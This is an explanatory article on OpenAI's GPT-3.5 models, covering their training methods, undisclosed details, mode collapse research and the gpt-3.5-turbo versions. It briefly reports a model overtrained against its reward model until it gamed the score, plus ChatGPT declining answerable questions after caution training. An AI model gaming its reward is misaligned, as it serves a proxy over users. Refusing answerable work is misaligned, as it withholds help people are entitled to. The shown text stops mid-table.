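# OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models: code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and -003, and gpt-3.5-turbo

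## From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5: the three models of 2022

GPT-3.5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI released from March 2022 onward, between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). The original ChatGPT ran on one of these models. Programmers used others through OpenAI's API, a paid service that takes text from a customer's program and sends back text from a model. OpenAI scheduled the last version in the API to shut down on 23 October 2026.

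OpenAI never published a paper on GPT-3.5. Outsiders worked out how it made the models by running their own tests and reading product announcements, employees' remarks and a documentation page that has since disappeared. The evidence is fairly consistent for the three models of 2022 (code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), though for most of that year users were wrong about how OpenAI had made them.

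### What a base model does

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a series of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model existing text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training, such as GPT-3, is called a base model. OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the largest version of GPT-3, which API customers knew as davinci, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

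Predicting the next token is a different task from doing what a user asks, as OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). On the web, an answer may follow a question, but so may more questions. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", the model produced similar prompts about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a sensible guess at how such a document might continue, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know about the moon landing.

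Users worked around the problem by writing prompts in which an answer was the most likely continuation. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University (2023) measured how much the wording of a prompt mattered. They gave davinci standard language tasks with prompts that ended in the word "Answer", then deleted that word. The share of outputs containing a usable answer dropped severely on most of the datasets they tried. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped. In part-of-speech tagging, davinci gave nothing usable without examples but learned the format from three. So the model had at least some of the relevant ability, but it was difficult to elicit.

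### How OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions

To fix this, OpenAI trained the model further on human judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the three-step training method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website.

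In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second step, labelers ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance and a two-point lead means an 88% chance.

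The third step was reinforcement learning. The tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters in small steps so that high-scoring answers became more probable. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective, in the plain PPO version, is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

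r(x, y) − β · log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is the answer that the model in training writes. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. In the second term, π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model from step one gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. If training has made an answer eight times as probable as it was after step one, the penalty on that answer is β times log 8, or about 2.1β.

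The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labelers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A model trained only to maximize the score will learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. With it, the ideal model, which PPO only approximates, multiplies the supervised model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. A large β therefore keeps the probabilities close to the supervised model's, while a small β concentrates them on the highest-scoring answers.

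Ouyang and colleagues also found that plain PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French, a decline they called an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. The term is the log-probability of that text multiplied by a coefficient γ, which is zero in plain PPO.

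Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone were rated above a well-prompted GPT-3 but below the PPO models. OpenAI estimated that the tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

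### March 2022: new versions of GPT-3 and Codex

On 15 March 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, describing them as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its models for writing code. Earlier models could only add to the end of a text, while the new ones could also insert a passage in the middle, based on the text before and after it. This is useful for programming, where people mostly work in existing files, and GitHub was already piloting the feature in its coding assistant Copilot. The announcement also introduced a second feature, rewriting a text according to an instruction, which ran on two separate models with "edit" in their names. The price stayed the same as for the previous davinci models.

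OpenAI did not mention that the two models were closely related, or that text-davinci-002 had a new base model. Under OpenAI's forum announcement, *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, one user remarked that text-davinci-002 handled post-Covid information well where text-davinci-001 did not, and asked whether it still had 175 billion parameters. The respondent confirmed that the model had additional training data from as late as June 2021, but declined to give the size of the dataset and did not address the parameter count.

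According to later documentation, code-davinci-002, which customers knew as a programming tool, was the base model of the new series, and text-davinci-002 was the same model tuned to follow instructions. The training data for code-davinci-002 mixed natural language with billions of lines of public source code.

OpenAI did this tuning with a method it called FeedME, which Ye and colleagues spell out as "Feedback Made Easy". Labelers scored model outputs for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 7. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate the outputs that scored 7, along with answers written by humans. Outputs with lower scores had no effect on this training. The final training uses no reward model and no KL penalty, and its examples are fixed before it starts. In PPO, by contrast, the model keeps producing new answers, and the scores on those answers determine how it is adjusted next.

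The two methods are more similar than they sound, because training on top-rated outputs also pushes a model toward what raters like. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project, said these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their behavior by imitating them, without any reinforcement learning of its own.

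### November 2022: text-davinci-003

text-davinci-003 followed on 28 November 2022, and this time the tuning was RLHF proper, with PPO and a reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. In its email to customers OpenAI promised better writing, a better grasp of complex instructions and longer texts. The price did not change. Leike was more restrained about it. In his words, which The Decoder reported in *GPT-3.5*, the model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than the base model underneath.

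The most concrete early comparison of text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 is Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* Scale AI is a data-labeling company that supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result, though it also reported unflattering numbers. The models had to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt contained only the instruction, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than its predecessor. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model did better, scoring 91.6% to the new model's 87.2%, a difference of eleven reviews. This is roughly what one would expect if the new model followed instructions better but had the same underlying ability. People who had already learned to write good prompts gained little on this kind of task.

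Users could see the change at once in free-form writing. text-davinci-003 could rhyme when asked for a rhyming poem, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do, and it made a fair attempt at iambic pentameter. It was also wordier. Scale AI found that its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer, and that when asked for a single sentence it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale AI recommended the older model to anyone who valued brevity.

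On conventional language tests, the tuned models had no general advantage. Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-003 about level with text-davinci-002 on most tasks and behind it on two, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The untuned code-davinci-002 often did best. When judging whether a laptop review was positive or negative about a particular feature, with no examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 got about 93% right, text-davinci-002 86% and text-davinci-003 84%. With three examples, the figures were 97%, 85% and 86%. The comparison is rough because the team ran code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset and the tuned models on many more, but the gap of eleven or twelve points with three examples is hard to attribute to that difference. Ye and colleagues interpreted these results as another case of the alignment tax.

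### The model index and the naming confusion

The name GPT-3.5 reached the public only at the end of this sequence, through a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". There OpenAI listed its models with their training methods and defined GPT-3.5 as a series trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. OpenAI has since taken the page down, though an archived copy exists and Ye and colleagues, among others, reported its contents while it was up. For the three models of 2022 it comes to this:

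| Model | Built on | Tuning | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | not disclosed | none (base model) | 15 March 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | 15 March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model | 28 November 2022 |

In the entry for text-davinci-003, "improvement on" could mean either that OpenAI started PPO from text-davinci-002 itself or that it went back to code-davinci-002 and tuned it afresh.

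The index seems to date from late November 2022, at least in the version that people read. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* called it "just released" while citing its entry for text-davinci-003, and AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg*, from December, treated GPT-3.5 as previously unannounced. However, a commenter on a later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, dates the index to October. Even after the index appeared, AIwire assigned text-davinci-002 to GPT-3, and Scale AI called text-davinci-003 the newest GPT-3 model.

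So for about eight months, users had no official way of knowing that text-davinci-002 was anything but a better-tuned GPT-3. The name suggested a second edition of text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned from the original davinci. This was a trap for research. Anyone who compared davinci with text-davinci-002 to see what instruction tuning does was also comparing two different pretraining runs, one of them with far more code and more recent text. The proper comparison was with code-davinci-002, which hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have thought of as the base of a text model. (There is a further trap for readers today. Scale AI shortened text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", and in August 2023 OpenAI gave exactly that name to an unrelated base model, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes as a replacement for GPT-3's curie and davinci.)

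The other misunderstanding was about the training method. Many people thought text-davinci-002 was the RLHF model from the InstructGPT paper, including the writer janus, who corrected the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The mistake was understandable because in January 2022 OpenAI had announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API and that RLHF was their core technique. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the API models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe in a forthcoming publication. OpenAI wrote this two months before it released text-davinci-002, and the index was the closest readers got to the promised publication.

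Whether this amounts to deception is disputed. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* calls it a definitive case of lying. One commenter objected that OpenAI never explicitly said the two were the same model, and that individual researchers did try to clear things up. Another asked whether anybody had read the documentation correctly before the index appeared. I think "lying" is too strong, because OpenAI did disclose a difference in the footnote. But "slightly different" is a poor description of leaving out reinforcement learning, which was the subject of the announcement.

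### What OpenAI did not disclose

For GPT-3, OpenAI published the number of parameters and layers, the batch size, the learning rate and the number of training tokens. It released none of these for GPT-3.5. The davinci name and the unchanged price suggest a model of roughly GPT-3's size, but that is a guess. The proportions of text and code in the training data are unknown, as is the computing power OpenAI used for training.

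The origin of code-davinci-002 is also unclear. OpenAI could have continued training the original davinci on newer text and code, or trained a new model from scratch. Ye and colleagues drew the link between the two series as a dashed line because the documentation did not explain how their training differed. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a summary of a December 2022 essay by Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot, describes the original davinci as very unlikely to be the base. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

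OpenAI also did not say how many demonstrations and top-rated outputs it used to tune text-davinci-002. For text-davinci-003, it did not publish the reward model or the value of β, or say whether the training included the extra pretraining term from the InstructGPT paper. In the index, OpenAI warned that models with the same training method might have learned from different data, since it generally used the best datasets available at the time. A difference in behavior between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may therefore come from PPO, newer data, or both.

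## Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

Early users of text-davinci-002 noticed that it followed instructions better than davinci and that its answers were much more alike. In November 2022, janus, who was then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, collected examples in the post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The term "mode collapse" comes from an older kind of image generator that tended to produce the same few pictures. For a language model, it means a strong bias toward a few outputs where many would be reasonable.

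janus mostly compared text-davinci-002 with the original davinci rather than with its true base model, code-davinci-002. janus suspected this in a footnote and added that code-davinci-002's choices of random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's, so the mismatch probably matters little for the number tests. The post doesn't compare the two models on its other examples.

### What janus observed

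janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, where software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. The replies were nearly identical, and what they had in common was the assertion that there is no one answer to this question. Many individual tokens had a probability above 99%. "Are AIs real?" brought out almost the same template. A commenter who repeated the bugs question got a milder result. The reply began with "Yes" 38% of the time, with "There" (usually leading into the evasive answer) 36% of the time, and went straight to "Bugs are real" another 12%. So the model gave a plain yes about half the time, though it still had very few ways of replying.

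At first janus suspected overfitting. OpenAI's tuning data might have contained many diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and a silly question might have triggered the same response. A story about LaMDA, the Google chatbot that engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed was sentient, changed janus's mind. It was meant to be narrated by the lawyer Lemoine had found for LaMDA and written as a "greentext", an anecdote in short lines as people post them on the forum 4chan. The narrator repeatedly left just as the story was getting started. When janus restarted from a slightly later point, the story ended the same way, with small differences such as whether the Google employees were disappointed or relieved. The tuning data can't have contained many such stories, so memorized endings seemed an unlikely explanation.

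The random numbers are the clearest case because we know what the right distribution looks like. A uniform distribution over the integers from 0 to 100 would give each just under 1%. davinci came fairly close to that, with a slight bias toward 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger bias toward 97. Over a range of prompts, text-davinci-002's top choice got roughly 10% to 70% of the probability and was usually 97, 33 or 42. Small changes in wording rarely changed the top choice.

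People are also bad at naming random numbers, so a lopsided distribution might be a good prediction of what a person would say. janus therefore tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favored the highest number. When janus had it imitate a Python interpreter printing a random integer, its distribution was fairly flat, flatter than davinci's though not flatter than code-davinci-002's. Most of the improvement disappeared when janus put the same code inside a chat.

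The last observations concern what janus called attractors, outputs that generated text keeps returning to after someone alters it midway. janus took an answer to a variant of the bugs question, generated at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. The answer ended by leaving the matter to the individual. When janus changed a word partway through and let the model continue, the text accommodated the change and finished with almost the same sentence. After a stranger edit, which said people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, the text ended with the original final sentence word for word. janus needed several attempts to find an edit that led the model to conclude instead that bugs are probably real, and even then the model gave the new continuation very high probabilities.

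Only some prompts caused mode collapse. The most likely to do so were questions, instructions, and prompts whose wording the model could copy. Worked examples that differed from one another could prevent it. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside had found that "GPT-3" described the shapes of letters as interchangeable arrangements of rectangles and lines. janus guessed from the style that the model was text-davinci-002. Given examples that each took a different approach, it produced reasonably accurate descriptions, so at least some of its apparent ignorance was due to mode collapse.

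### Why a higher temperature does not undo it

Several people told janus that this was just what a lower temperature looks like. For each possible next token i, a language model computes a score z_i, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. If tuning had only multiplied every score by a constant, raising T by the same factor would restore the original probabilities.

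Suppose the tuning has done something else and, at T = 1, one token has 99% of the probability, one sensible alternative has 0.95%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.05%.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored token | 99% | 88% | 24% |
| Sensible alternative | 0.95% | 3% | 2% |
| All nonsense tokens together | 0.05% | 9% | 74% |

Raising the temperature increases the relative probability of the least likely tokens most. At T = 1.9, the sensible alternative is about 9 times more likely relative to the favorite than it was before, but each of the 50,000 nonsense tokens is about 6,000 times more likely. The alternative's probability never exceeds 4% at any temperature.

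janus's own tests went much the same way. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into word salad, but up to the first nonsense token they still followed the usual template. The real model held up better at 1.4 than the invented one would, since a 9% chance of nonsense at each such step would soon wreck a paragraph. Its nonsense tokens must have started with even less probability.

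The random-number results show more simply that changing the temperature cannot turn davinci's distribution into text-davinci-002's. Dividing all the scores by T never changes their order, so the most probable token is the same at every temperature. But davinci's most probable number was 42 and text-davinci-002's was 97, and janus saw no correlation between the two models' rankings, except that both sometimes ranked 42 highly.

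janus put more weight on the attractors, having found nothing like them in the base model even at low temperatures. This part of the case is weaker. Other researchers at Conjecture later ran the greentext prompt ten times on davinci at temperature 0.3, and in six of the ten someone left within a few lines. Three of the rest got stuck repeating themselves. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF who had worked at OpenAI, also doubted that collapse on unfamiliar prompts revealed a deep change in the model. Scaling up all the scores would produce that too, he pointed out, though he granted that tuning does something slightly more sophisticated.

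### The dispute over the cause

janus originally attributed the mode collapse to RLHF in the post's title. Within days of publication, janus learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002 and withdrew the attribution, but not the observations. RLHF had seemed a plausible cause because pretraining rewards a model for matching the actual uncertainty about the next token, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for whatever scores highest.

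RLHF clearly did have this effect in two other cases. OpenAI had once trained a summarization model too hard against its reward model, and the summaries all followed one template, which included the misspelling "postponees". Christiano had told janus about another model, which OpenAI had accidentally overtrained to produce text with positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the opening. Usually the plot got there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started a new story with a wedding in it. Both cases involved extreme training, so they don't show what RLHF normally does.

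In his comments on the post, Christiano argued that much of the narrowing was intended. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, users want it to say "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times out of five. But he expected a model of this quality to say "yes" every time, which loses the information about its uncertainty. Variety is also useful in practice, for instance when a user wants several drafts to choose from.

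Intention doesn't explain the preference for 97, for which Christiano had a different argument. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so its score can't reflect that 97 is a fine answer once but a bad one if the language model gives it every time. Small accidental differences in score then matter a great deal. The ideal RLHF model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. To use invented figures, if β were 0.1 and the reward model happened to score 97 half a point above 42, the odds of 97 over 42 would increase by a factor of about 150. Christiano thought that RLHF could in principle learn to randomize properly but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

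The same argument applies to FeedME, the method OpenAI did use, because its raters also judged each answer separately. After Jan Leike's remark about where the top-rated answers came from, janus also suggested that text-davinci-002's mode collapse might have come from imitating models that had already collapsed. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this without the earlier models' outputs.

text-davinci-003 offered a partial test, since OpenAI had trained it with PPO. In March 2023 the group at Conjecture that had rerun the greentext compared it with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not favor 97. The group then measured entropy, defined as −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. An even spread over 101 integers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. Putting 70% on one number and spreading the rest evenly brings it down to 2.9. Across four further comparisons, two of them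 with janus's prompts and two with computer code, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned ones. The group concluded that RLHF was no more prone to mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning, and perhaps less, because of the KL penalty.

That is useful evidence against simply blaming RLHF for mode collapse, but it comes from only a handful of prompts. The KL penalty also offers limited protection if, as in InstructGPT, it keeps the model close to a supervised version that may already have collapsed. The group also inferred that RLHF-generated samples probably didn't cause the collapse in text-davinci-002. This doesn't follow, because text-davinci-003 came out eight months later and can't have supplied those samples.

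The writer gwern was unconvinced for another reason. He replied that anyone who asked text-davinci-003 for more than a few poems got cheerful rhyming verse whatever the instructions, while text-davinci-002 could still switch forms. He ranked davinci as the most varied, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, nearly the reverse of what the number test suggested. He argued that the entropy of the next token is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can have many possible words at every step and still bring every text to the same scene, such as a wedding party. He proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One of the researchers answered that they had tried this and given up, because OpenAI's embedding model placed similar answers far apart.

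*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) later supported gwern's ranking. It examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different authors. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguished variety in the next token from variety in finished outputs. It found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently, so both sides may have measured real effects.

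### Controlled experiments since 2023

OpenAI did not disclose its training data, so researchers studied open models that they could tune themselves or examine after each step of training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but they contradicted one another about as often. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, which Kirk and colleagues took as evidence for the effect janus had described.

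In their experiments, strengthening the KL penalty should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but it reduced the variety further. In early tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference between the methods, possibly because their measures suited only short texts. They also did not compare either tuned model with the untuned one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much variety the supervised step had already removed.

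Later experiments found that fine-tuning can greatly reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the Tulu 3 models, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, continue poems. On a scale where 100% means completely dissimilar, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

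In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. The "Think" line learned to reason from the outputs of two other models, while the "Instruct" line learned from a broader mixture. A third line, "RL-Zero", applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much the variety in meaning changed at each step, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

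| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitating the outputs of a few other models was enough to remove most of the variety, which makes it quite plausible that FeedME did the same to text-davinci-002. The table doesn't rule out that RLHF also reduces variety, because the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 largely rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, rather than answers that people like. Some of the loss is also welcome, because a model's answers vary less when it stops making mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

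Their measurements also support gwern's point about finished texts. For short stories, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the tuned model wrote much the same stories in more varied words.

Tuning can amount to a lower temperature if, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, raters favor familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They modeled this bias by adding α · log π_ref(y | x) to the reward, where π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, and α is the strength of the bias. The ideal RLHF model then gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. This is exactly the effect of a lower temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged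 equally correct, they found a bias toward the text to which a base model gave a higher probability.

Such a bias would exaggerate the reference model's favorites but could not replace them, so it can't explain a move from 42 to 97 unless something else had already changed the order. In the closest successor to janus's number test, described in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. All five picked 7 most often. The base model favored it only slightly, while the tuned versions were about ten or more times as far from an even spread, and Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least biased of the four. Adjusting for temperature did not remove the differences, so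 here too sharpening explains only part of the change.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models covered the range more evenly, but they avoided repeats, which a random sequence would contain. Other models still fail to give random answers. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3, asked for a random weekday, answers Wednesday about 80% of the time.

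Asking for several answers at once seems to be the most practical remedy. Zhang and colleagues had models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet write five responses with a probability attached to each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one response. The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with single requests, 2.93 with a plain request for five, and 3.01 with the probabilities added. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Zhang's method worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that nothing done after training can fully restore variety, but the only remedy they tried was switching off the model's written reasoning.

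A related claim is that different companies' models have converged on the same outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported only two clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* had judged the similarity of answers to the same prompt against a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% still passed the threshold for being nearly the same. The original pairs passed two to three times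 as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team asked people to write metaphors about time, so it is unknown how much of this convergence is peculiar to language models.

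## ChatGPT, the gpt-3.5-turbo versions and Chatbot Arena

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after text-davinci-003. It made both models by applying RLHF to GPT-3.5 models, but tuned ChatGPT separately for conversation. In March 2023, OpenAI began releasing cheaper versions for programmers under the name gpt-3.5-turbo.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but with different data. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's side. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue, mixed it with these conversations, and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning.

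To train the reward model, OpenAI randomly picked messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. The rankings therefore covered mid-conversation replies, such as answers to follow-up questions. OpenAI then tuned the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

OpenAI said only that ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. That fits code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, both released that March, but OpenAI did not say which it used. It also did not say how many trainers, conversations or rankings were involved.

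In one of OpenAI's examples of the new tuning's effect, InstructGPT and ChatGPT were both asked about the time Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit.

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, and that this was hard to fix through training. The right answer for a model depends on what the model knows, but in supervised fine-tuning it imitates a person who knows different things. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. When OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious, it declined questions it could have answered correctly. ChatGPT was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

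### The versions in the API

On 1 March 2023 OpenAI began selling access to gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes as the same model ChatGPT used. It cost $2 per million tokens, a tenth the price of text-davinci-003. OpenAI said it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December. Programs using gpt-3.5-turbo had to send a list of messages, each labeled with its sender, instead of one block of text, though the software still turned the list into a single series of tokens for the model.

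OpenAI released five more versions over the following eleven months. The prices below are launch prices in dollars per million tokens. Context length is the amount of text the model can handle at once.

| Version | Release | Context (tokens) | Input price | Output price | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | 4K | $2.00 | $2.00 | First chat version in the API |
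| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 4K | $1.50 | $2.00 | Function calling |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 16K | $3.00 | $4.00 | Longer context |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 4K | $1.50 | $2.00 | Continues plain text, like text-davinci-003 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 6 November 2023 | 16K | $1.00 | $2.00 | JSON mode, several function calls at once |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Announced 25 January 2024 | 16K | $0.50 | $1.50 | More reliable formatting, lower price |

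OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the first version at $15 for input and $20 for output. These prices almost certainly have a misplaced decimal point, because both are exactly ten times those of the June version.

Function calling lets a model use other software. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that a developer first describes the available functions, such as one that looks up the weather. The model can then respond to a question about the weather in Boston with the function's name and the argument "Boston" in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the developer's program runs the function. JSON mode, which OpenAI added in November, ensures that the output is valid JSON, but not that its contents are correct.

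In August 2023 OpenAI also let customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo on their example conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, training on a file of 100,000 tokens three times would cost $2.40. Using the resulting model cost eight times as much as using the ordinary one, until OpenAI cut the price in November.

The instruct version was for customers whose programs still relied on text-davinci-003 and related models, which OpenAI was about to retire. OpenAI said it had trained the replacement "similarly to text-davinci-003". By then the chat interface accounted for 97% of GPT usage in the API. But the older interface could return up to five alternatives for each token, with their scores, a feature that the chat interface still lacked and that Willison (2023) highlighted in *LLM 0.11*.

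A program that requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" without specifying a snapshot got whichever version OpenAI currently recommended. OpenAI switched the name from the March version to the June version on 27 June 2023. It planned to switch to the November version on 11 December but dropped the plan. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced that the name would move directly from the June version to the January one. A study that reports results for "gpt-3.5-turbo" without a date or a snapshot could therefore refer to any of three models.

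These models' knowledge hardly changed between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* still lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 for the last version, which was released more than two years later. This suggests that OpenAI kept retuning a model it had pretrained long before, though the company never confirmed this.

In October 2023, a Microsoft paper on code generation listed gpt-3.5-turbo as having 20 billion parameters, but its authors withdrew it and said the figure came from a news article. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) inferred from the API's output probabilities that the model represents each token internally with about 4,096 numbers. That is typical of models with 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger.

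### How behavior changed between March and June 2023

Many users suspected in the summer of 2023 that OpenAI's models were getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, at a temperature of 0.1 to limit randomness. These are their main results for GPT-3.5, from the version of the paper they revised that October:

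| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in an interval | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 2% | 8% |
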